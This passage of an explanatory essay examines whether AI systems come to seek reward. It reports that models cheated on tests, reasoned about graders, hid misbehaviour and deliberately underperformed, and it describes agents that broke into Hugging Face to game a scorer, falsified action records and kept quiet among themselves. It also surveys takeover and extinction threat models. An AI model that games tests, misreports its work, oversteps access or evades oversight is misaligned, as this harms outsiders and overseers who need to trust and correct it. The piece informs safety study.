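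The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three are for the same model on the same tasks. The interval in the second row is so wide because leaving out the attempts discards all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. By the usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

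These figures are weak evidence of why the model cheated. METR was testing a finished model, so GPT-5.6 Sol received no reward for cheating. It may have been following habits that had been rewarded in training, which would fit Turner's account, or trying to satisfy a grader it assumed was present, which would be closer to Cohen's. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

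METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because a company that notices this much cheating would probably notice worse. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. There were already hints of this. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was more than repeating a trick that had once worked, because the model gave up part of its score to avoid detection.

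### Models that reason about their grader

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it is thinking about who will score it. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya did this for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model playing an accountant in a test would be metagaming if it reasoned about what the testers want to see, but not if it reasoned about what the company's records show.

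They examined copies of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, saved at different points during reinforcement learning. This training was meant to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. Over this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although none of the training tasks were tests of that kind. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in tests of ability as well. In at least one scenario it became more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

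The model's guesses were often vague or wrong. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it guessed was judging it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety tests. METR had noticed the same pattern in GPT-5, which sometimes correctly identified a test but attributed it to Redwood.

Thinking about a grader did not always make the model behave worse. In a scenario that tests whether a model will misreport its own answers to a safety board, this reasoning increased during training, but misbehaviour ended at about the same rate as it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's late 2025 study and found no misbehaviour. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because o3 had rarely succeeded in cheating during this part of its training and so had few bad habits that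 could spread.

Safety training had mixed effects. In a scenario that gives the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of cases and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of this stage and the model's release. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test where the model learned that a high score would prevent its release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model in the log scenario learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

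*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a hostile response to their post, disputes their reading of the published transcripts. The criticism has some merit. One transcript comes from a test that asks the model whether a question is part of its developers' oversight, and a model can hardly answer that without thinking about oversight. A model can also mention reward for many reasons. It may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems.

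### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the question without relying on what models write. They reasoned that if a model is trying to please its grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. A model that only follows habits, or cares about what its users want, should behave much as before.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a situation in which they had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers put the claims in documents rather than in the task instructions because a model might disbelieve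 such odd claims or recognise them as a test. GPT-5.5 did recognise a more direct version as a test, and it handed in the code that users were supposed to prefer.

The table gives the share of cases in which each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

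The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model's beliefs about the grader mattered much more as training went on. The late copy broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as after (87 per cent), so that figure does not mean that the documents made it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Its later honesty therefore seems to have depended largely on what it thought would score well.

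The team also looked at harmless choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the late copies sided with the grader against users or developers more than the early ones did, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the model's preferences changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the late copies had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

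In another experiment, the team tested versions of OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the documents shifted these versions' behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training a model to exploit faulty tests seems to make it follow its grader more generally, which fits the idea that cheating can spread.

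These experiments count against the view that trained models only repeat whatever earned reward in the past. The late copies of o3 had learned something closer to "find out what the grader wants and do that", as Cohen predicted for agents that must succeed in many different settings. But this is still some way from the reward story. The copies had received no safety training, so they were not the product OpenAI released. And a model that does what it thinks its grader wants is still trying to earn approval and has not tried to take control of whatever gives it.

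### What would show that a model wants reward

Researchers have often caught models exploiting faulty tests, and have occasionally seen them tamper with their reward in laboratory settings. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary training made a model value reward as a lasting goal. A test based on Turner's definition could repeatedly offer a model the choice between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task, in as many settings as possible. Turner has since said he would be convinced by a model that chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time and tried to influence the reward signal itself, provided nobody had told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

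Even that result would leave some doubt about the cause, because a language model's training data includes many stories about machines obsessed with reward, and the model might be imitating them. Repeating the experiment with a model trained only on text that never mentions AI would help, though training a capable model on such restricted text would be hard.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might also please its grader for the sake of something else, such as avoiding changes to its aims or gaining influence later. Their experiment cannot distinguish such a model from one that values approval for its own sake, because both follow the grader while it is watching. Extending their method might separate the two. Experimenters could convince some copies of a model that the grade decides whether its developers will alter it, and others that the developers will delete the grade unread.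 A model that wanted only to avoid being altered would have no reason to please the grader in the second case, while one that valued the grade itself would keep trying.

The reward story also requires an agent that cares about its reward over a long period. The promise test measures only whether a model will break its word to finish its current task. A more relevant test would give a model the chance to give up reward now to get more later, as Cohen's agent does whenever it spends effort guarding the camera.

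## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents went much further to pass a test than the models in these experiments had. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software, and agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The report appeared on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research.

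### The test and the attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

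Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow the attack. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day some of them found a way to leave each other messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face escalated on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. METR counted 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and work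 in groups. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers downloaded four private collections of code and gained access to passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system. The company had found the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, and saw no evidence that the attackers had altered its public models or datasets.

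OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) singles out this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI stopped the test that day, and by 25 July it had halted all work with the research model.

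### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a program would check the record of their actions to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

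METR concludes that this is mainly why they attacked Hugging Face. They were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. An agent that can already generate the flag has little need for an answer key. Many of the agents were confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

METR also looked at the reasons the agents gave in their chains of thought. It took 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined the attack, and used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to find and label each agent's reasons. Most agents gave more than one.

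| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of them and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. These motives are hard to separate, because an agent might seek the records to learn about the scorer.

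METR says only that the attack "seemed" to have this main motive, and it did not check the labels in detail. Its team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the team. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover, agreed the seven questions with METR in advance, and could remove confidential material, though METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. One reader of an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as official transport accident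 investigators.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In its timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face calls the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat the evaluation, which fits either OpenAI's account or METR's. Those two accounts may partly describe different days. OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents were asking each other for test material from Hugging Face, while METR's sample comes from 11 July, when the agents had known how to produce the flag for more than two days.

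Learning how the scorer works is closer to the reward story than exploiting a weak test by stealing an answer, because it is a step towards controlling the score. Some agents went further and found ways to falsify the record of their actions, so that it showed a command they had not run. METR found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always as a small trial. The agents expected the scorer to judge them by that record, much as Cohen's agent receives its reward through the camera, so a false record would have had the same effect as the slip of paper.

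METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts an early suggestion in Fortune (2026) that they might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and one carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data.

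### How closely it matches the reward story

The incident comes closest to the reward story at the third link, where the machine acts against people. The agents focused on whatever decided their score, and they knowingly broke into a company that had no part in the test. At least one also weighed the value of information, as Cohen's argument requires. It had prepared an experiment on the scorer to run when it submitted its answer, but cancelled it after estimating that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and that the risk of spoiling its score might be above 20 per cent.

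Other agents did things that Cohen's agent would not do. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not watch the scorer work. Some therefore left behind small programs to report on the scorer to the other agents. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own task, and one volunteer received a message asking it to accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of a good score, so they sacrificed little. But one hesitated to give up its remaining time, then seems to have gone ahead partly because the result would be valuable to so many others, a reason that would carry no weight for an agent that maximises only its own reward.

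Nobody had told the agents to cooperate on these tasks, although OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. Cohen warned that an advanced agent could bribe the agents set to watch it, but these agents kept quiet without a bribe. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. The agents had no instructions to monitor each other, so this is only indirect evidence about AI supervisors, but it gives developers a reason not to rely on one copy of a model to report another.

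The agents were trying to pass one test, and they gathered credentials and computer access because these might help. They showed no sign of trying to keep a high score forever, or of seeking unlimited resources to protect one. One leading coordinator seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when other agents found no connection to the test equipment there, though it may have run out of time. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some wrote only that they would wait.

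A group of agents can keep doing damage even if each one pursues only its current task, because later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and much more time. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of an internal system.

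The other links are much weaker. These agents were capable enough to break into a well-defended company, but by 13 July they had not found a general way to beat the scorer they imagined, and they never learned that they didn't need one. People also stopped them, though slowly. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring depends partly on reading the agents' reasoning, and these agents wrote openly about their plans and rarely thought about hiding them from people. The machine in the reward story would have a strong reason to hide its plans until it was ready.

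### A fault in the test, the training or the goal

One explanation is that OpenAI ran a badly designed test in an insecure place. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises warnings the company missed or did not act on. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but said there was no need to stop it. In early July agents put a shared service out of action, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for other ways to score. Those with more time to reason were more likely to end up on the message board.

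The test conditions clearly made a large difference. When OpenAI later gave a model the software and standing instructions that its customers use, the model's tendency to break into forbidden systems during the test fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls such results preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. Better security and fairer tests would not explain why the agents responded to an impossible task by attacking someone else's computers instead of reporting that it was impossible.

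OpenAI's review of the training suggests an answer. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no means of setting it, so it took control of the machine to change the time, and was also rewarded. Both kinds of behaviour became more common during training that contributed to the research model. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

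This supports Turner's view that training strengthens whatever it rewards. It would also be the more hopeful explanation, since developers could correct the training. But the problem is unlikely to be limited to one research model, because some of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen, but admits that some still get through. Any developer that trains agents on large numbers of automatically scored tasks faces the same problem.

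The incident therefore supports part of the reward story, since it shows that agents from ordinary commercial research can work hard to find out how someone will score them, and harm outsiders along the way. It does not show that they value reward for its own sake. As in METR's earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents may have been following habits from training or trying to satisfy an imagined grader. Most of the trouble came from impossible tasks, but this doesn't settle what the agents valued, because even an agent that cared only about its score would normally solve a task honestly if that was the easiest way to pass. METR might have learned more from the training records, but its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

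Both organisations revised their accounts as they learned more. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. It also said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate, and that Astra had not taken part. The technical report then disclosed that the model that regained control of an internal system on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra. METR's transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity on its first two visits, and it discovered the falsified records only on its third, when it had nearly all the transcripts.

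Other incidents in 2026 suggest a similar motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings, to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced that motive.

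## Whether a hostile machine could kill everyone

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company shut out the last of them within days and nobody died. Both doomsday stories end with a machine that people cannot shut out. Alfonseca and colleagues do not explain how it would win, and Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would find a way. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe, has examined part of this question in detail.

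### RAND's three routes

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and described it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

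The team defined extinction as the death of every person, so the collapse of civilisation did not count. They examined only whether a machine could kill everyone, not whether it would have that goal. They considered three methods: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the atmosphere.

They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if a machine could fire them all, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs did, and the fallout would be too little to ruin all the world's farmland. The result would still be the worst disaster in history. The AI researcher Toby Walsh estimates that today's arsenals could kill about half of humanity, mostly through famine, according to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*.

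This finding depends on the size of present arsenals. Edward Geist, also of RAND, agreed that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but told a panel covered by The Debrief that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might. Not everyone accepts the claim about existing weapons. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that treats nuclear war as an extinction threat this century, though an unlikely one.

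A machine would also have to get the weapons fired. Gulf News reports that RAND judged this impossible "at present" because of the safeguards on nuclear command, but said this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if a machine broke in. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a republished CNN report, that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. She notes that someone had to carry Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, inside on a USB drive. Walsh uses the same worm to show that isolation can fail. Stuxnet supports both points, because it got past the isolation but only with a person's help.

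The RAND team did consider engineered disease a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the machine would have to reach them too. Its scenario also had people overseeing and carrying out the attack. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told CNN that a design on a computer is a long way from a working weapon, and that laws and supply controls already stop most people who have a design from building the weapon.

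The team found that speeding up ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the machine would need to have them made on an industrial scale without international monitors finding out.

Two of the three routes therefore remained possible, though very difficult. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) gives a more comforting version, in which the researchers admitted that they could not rule out extinction but thought they probably should. Vermeer is less reassuring in his own article, where he writes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill us all.

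### What the machine would need, and how long it would take

The team identified four things a machine would need. It would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep working after the people who supported it were gone. If it lacked any of these, Vermeer says, the attempt would fail. He thinks someone could build a machine with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

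The first requirement does not fit the reward story well. Cohen's agent has no objective except reward, and people die because it takes what they need. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team did not study a machine whose industry gradually crowds people out. Such a machine would not have to hunt down isolated survivors, because its expansion would eventually reach them. But it would need far more equipment than a machine that was only trying to kill people.

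All of this would take time. According to an analysis in *Nature*, relayed by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, an AI would need a considerable ability to act in the physical world, and people might detect and stop it before the damage became irreversible. A chemical industry would be harder to hide than a program because it needs sites, workers, raw materials and power.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that a machine already in control would not need to act quickly. It could order some people to act against others, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext. If one attempt failed, it could try again a century later. This is a good answer to the claim that slowness protects people, but only after they have lost control. Before then, the longer the machine needs to prepare, the longer people have to find it. RAND's survivors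 would be safe only if the machine lost power along with everyone else, so the question depends mostly on whether a machine could take control and keep it.

Nobody has a good way to test whether a hostile machine could kill everyone. Vermeer told *Nature* in September 2026 that some predictions of extinction rest on so many untestable assumptions that the debate risks resembling one about faith, and in the *Los Angeles Times* he called such forecasts "prophecies". Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* contrasts them with a fear that physicists working towards the atomic bomb had in 1942, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists calculated how fast the air would lose heat, found that the reaction could not sustain itself, and carried out the first test in 1945.

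The physicists could answer their question because they knew the relevant laws. RAND could make the same kind of calculation for warheads and gases, and did. Nobody can calculate who would win a contest between humanity and a machine that does not exist, so Vermeer's complaint also applies to anyone who is certain that people would win.

### How far a program is from every joule

In the reward story, Cohen's agent keeps taking energy because a little more always makes its reward signal a little safer. The story's ending depends on how much the agent would have to build before people ran short of energy, which anyone can estimate roughly from three numbers.

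The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors, and AI accounts for only part of it. All human energy use, including fuel for vehicles, heating and factories, averages around 20,000 gigawatts. About 174 million gigawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect about 30 per cent of that back into space.

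| Energy flow | Average power | Compared with data centres | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres in 2025 | 55 gigawatts | 1 | 0 |
| All human energy use | about 20,000 gigawatts | about 360 times | 8 to 9 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 174 million gigawatts | about 3 million times | 21 to 22 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because a unit of electricity does more work than a unit of energy in raw fuel. If data centres doubled their consumption every three years, they would match humanity's present energy use in about 25 years and the sunlight in about 65. The last doubling would require as much new equipment as all the earlier ones together.

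A machine that built its own power supply on empty land could also produce several times as much energy as humanity uses before it had to compete for farmland. Averaged over day and night, a solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land. Matching humanity's energy use would take about 2 million square kilometres, an area about the size of Mexico. Solar farms covering the Sahara would supply more than four times what humanity uses.

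A hostile machine might find it easier to seize what people have already built than to build its own. Farmers depend on diesel and on fertiliser made with natural gas, so a machine that diverted these fuels to its own use could cause famine long before it had covered a desert with its own equipment. But people run the power stations, gas fields and ships, so the machine would lose its energy supply if they starved or stopped work.

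### A machine that still needs repairs

A program that killed everyone today would probably stop running soon afterwards, because its hardware depends on people. A data centre's fans and power supplies wear out, and its chips fail. Replacements come from factories that need purified chemicals, precision machinery and steady electricity, supplied by people in many countries. Power stations need fuel or spare parts, and someone has to repair the lines after a storm.

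An agent that cared about its long-term reward would have to take its dependence on people into account. Suppose it gets 0.6 units of reward a day by behaving well and could get 1 a day by seizing its reward signal, but without people its computers would fail after a year. Seizing the signal would bring at most 365 units. Ten years of good behaviour would bring about 2,190, and by then it might have robots that could keep it running for centuries. The agent therefore has a reason to wait, and to encourage anyone who is building robots.

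Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks the stage to watch is when robots can build power plants and factories, including factories for more robots. He told CNN that such robots would in some sense be a new form of life, and that people could, without noticing, lose the ability to switch them off. Such robots are still a distant prospect. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling his company's Optimus robot, and nobody has robots that can build one another from raw materials.

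A machine that relied on people for maintenance would need only some of them, and it could pay them, threaten them or deceive them about the purpose of the work. Its need for workers to keep the power on would not protect anyone else. RAND's fourth requirement is therefore a strong obstacle to killing every person but a weaker one to taking control.

### Whether intelligence is enough

The political writer Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, doubts that any amount of intelligence would be enough to defeat humanity. The CCP, or Chinese Communist Party, is one of many institutions that a machine would have to overcome. Hanania, who calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low, argues that extra intelligence often brings diminishing returns. It makes no difference to problems as easy as multiplying five by five, and barely helps with problems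 as hard as predicting the size of the world economy in 2250. He thinks taking over the world is one of the hard problems.

A chess program can practise in simulation because the simulated game is identical to the real one. A simulation of human society would differ from the real thing in ways the machine could discover only through real-world tests, and fully testing a plan to rule the world would mean carrying it out. Society is also very hard to simulate, partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Three people form three pairs, six people form fifteen, and a country contains millions of people as well as the organisations they belong to.

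The machine could instead proceed one step at a time, winning over a few engineers, then its company, then a government. Hanania replies that each opponent would be harder than the last, and that delay would give people time to respond or to build other AIs against it. He thinks a clever enough machine would foresee these problems and settle for making its company more efficient, as its designers wanted. Cohen also expects an agent too weak to take over to behave well. The two disagree about whether a machine could ever become strong enough.

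Hanania published a selection of readers' objections with his answers. The most important objection was that killing people is easier than controlling them. A machine trying to kill everyone would not need to understand politics well enough to run a country. One reader compared the task to driving from Los Angeles to New York. A person can do that by heading in roughly the right direction and avoiding the nearest cars, without predicting what every other driver will do. Hanania accepted the point and said that complexity now seemed the wrong way to approach the subject.

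He may have conceded too much. The drive is easy because the other drivers also want to avoid a crash, and governments built the roads for such journeys. A machine attacking people would face opponents who changed their behaviour to stop it. RAND's analysis also suggests that killing most people is much easier than killing everyone, and the last survivors would be the hardest to reach.

Other readers emphasised speed. A person who is already unbeatable at noughts and crosses wouldn't play better with more intelligence, but would still lose to a machine if they had to play a million games in a week. One reader pointed out that a program can run many copies of itself and talk to thousands of people at once, which nobody has experience of resisting, but added that the machine would still have to build physical things at a normal pace.

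Hanania found his best answer in a debate between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker argued that thinking a thousand times faster would not make science advance a thousand times faster. If each extra detail in a theory doubles the number of possible theories, a machine a thousand times faster could search through theories with only about ten more details, because doubling ten times multiplies the number by 1,024. Scientists also have to wait for experiments, clinical trials and space probes to produce results. The mathematical results that AI models produced in 2026 do not contradict this, since proofs don't require experiments. Hanania thinks these limits do not rule out a machine that could destroy humanity, but would give people more time to make it safe.

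A machine without a body could act through people, which is the reply that best fits what is known about AI. One of Hanania's readers observed that the inventor of Bitcoin, who uses the name Satoshi Nakamoto, became a billionaire without anyone seeing him. A machine that made money online could pay strangers to do physical work without revealing who had hired them. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told CNN that a much more capable system might trick a scientist, since scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run. But any helper might become suspicious and report it.

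Walsh thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power, because a machine trying to turn the planet into factories would meet planning rules, lawsuits and public anger long before it finished. These obstacles would matter most while it was still weak and working in the open. Soares is unconcerned about such details. He fears a machine that can improve itself, start from almost nothing and invent weapons better than any it could steal. Xing calls this handwaving and wants a chain of physical evidence. One answer to that demand comes from a reader of Hanania's essay, who argued that nobody can list the moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will make, but anyone can predict that he will win. But that prediction relies on Carlsen's record of beating strong players at chess, and no machine has a record of defeating a society.

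### What present systems cannot do

According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Losing control is less extreme than extinction, the outcome RAND studied, since people could lose control of a machine and survive.

The break-in at Hugging Face five months later shows how uneven the necessary abilities are. The agents got into real systems and kept working towards one aim for several days, but they rarely tried to hide their plans from people. They did not control any power stations or factories, and they ran on computers that OpenAI's staff could switch off.

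Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet by infecting large numbers of computers. Other experts quoted in Gulf News said the internet is too divided for machines to seize all of it. Even if Amodei is right, the infected computers would depend on people for electricity and repairs. An attack on power grids, water systems or banks could kill many people, but it would also damage the services that keep the agents running.

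## Pinker and Alexander on whether anyone would build such a machine

The physical obstacles to a takeover matter only if someone builds a machine that would attempt one. In the autumn of 2026, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander publicly debated how likely that is. Pinker had expressed doubts in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast with an ending in which a superintelligence kills everyone in 2030.

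In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most doomsday scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander answered with a letter of his own, and Pinker (2026) replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. The two are closer on policy than this exchange suggests. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report that relays The Decoder, says Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. In a satirical commentary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both men consider the technology dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. They disagree about what a much more capable machine would be like.

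### Intelligence as a single quantity

Pinker thinks the doomsday stories treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull people, clever people, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. In November, Robbins reports, he called intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at long division and useless at everything else. He also argues that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

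Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model in the series will be more intelligent than people. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which claimed to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. It argued that size is not a single quantity either, since a snake may be many feet long and only a few inches tall. But a cruise ship is larger than a person by any measure, so a word that is vague in close cases can still be clear in extreme ones.

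Alexander also offers evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the shared component *g*, which Pinker has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI models, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

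That figure supports a narrower conclusion than he wants. Large companies have more staff, more offices and more cash than small ones, so a single "size" factor would explain much of the variation among companies too. That wouldn't show that a company a thousand times larger than any existing one is possible, or that it would be good at everything. Developers build each new model with more computing power and data, which improves most abilities at once. The common factor is therefore a good reason to expect the next model to do better on most of the tests we have. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that nobody has a test for, such as running a secret campaign against several governments. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, an email discussion with Pinker, Hanania suggested that weak objections to *g* may have primed people to imagine one scale of intelligence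 that runs across species and on into machines.

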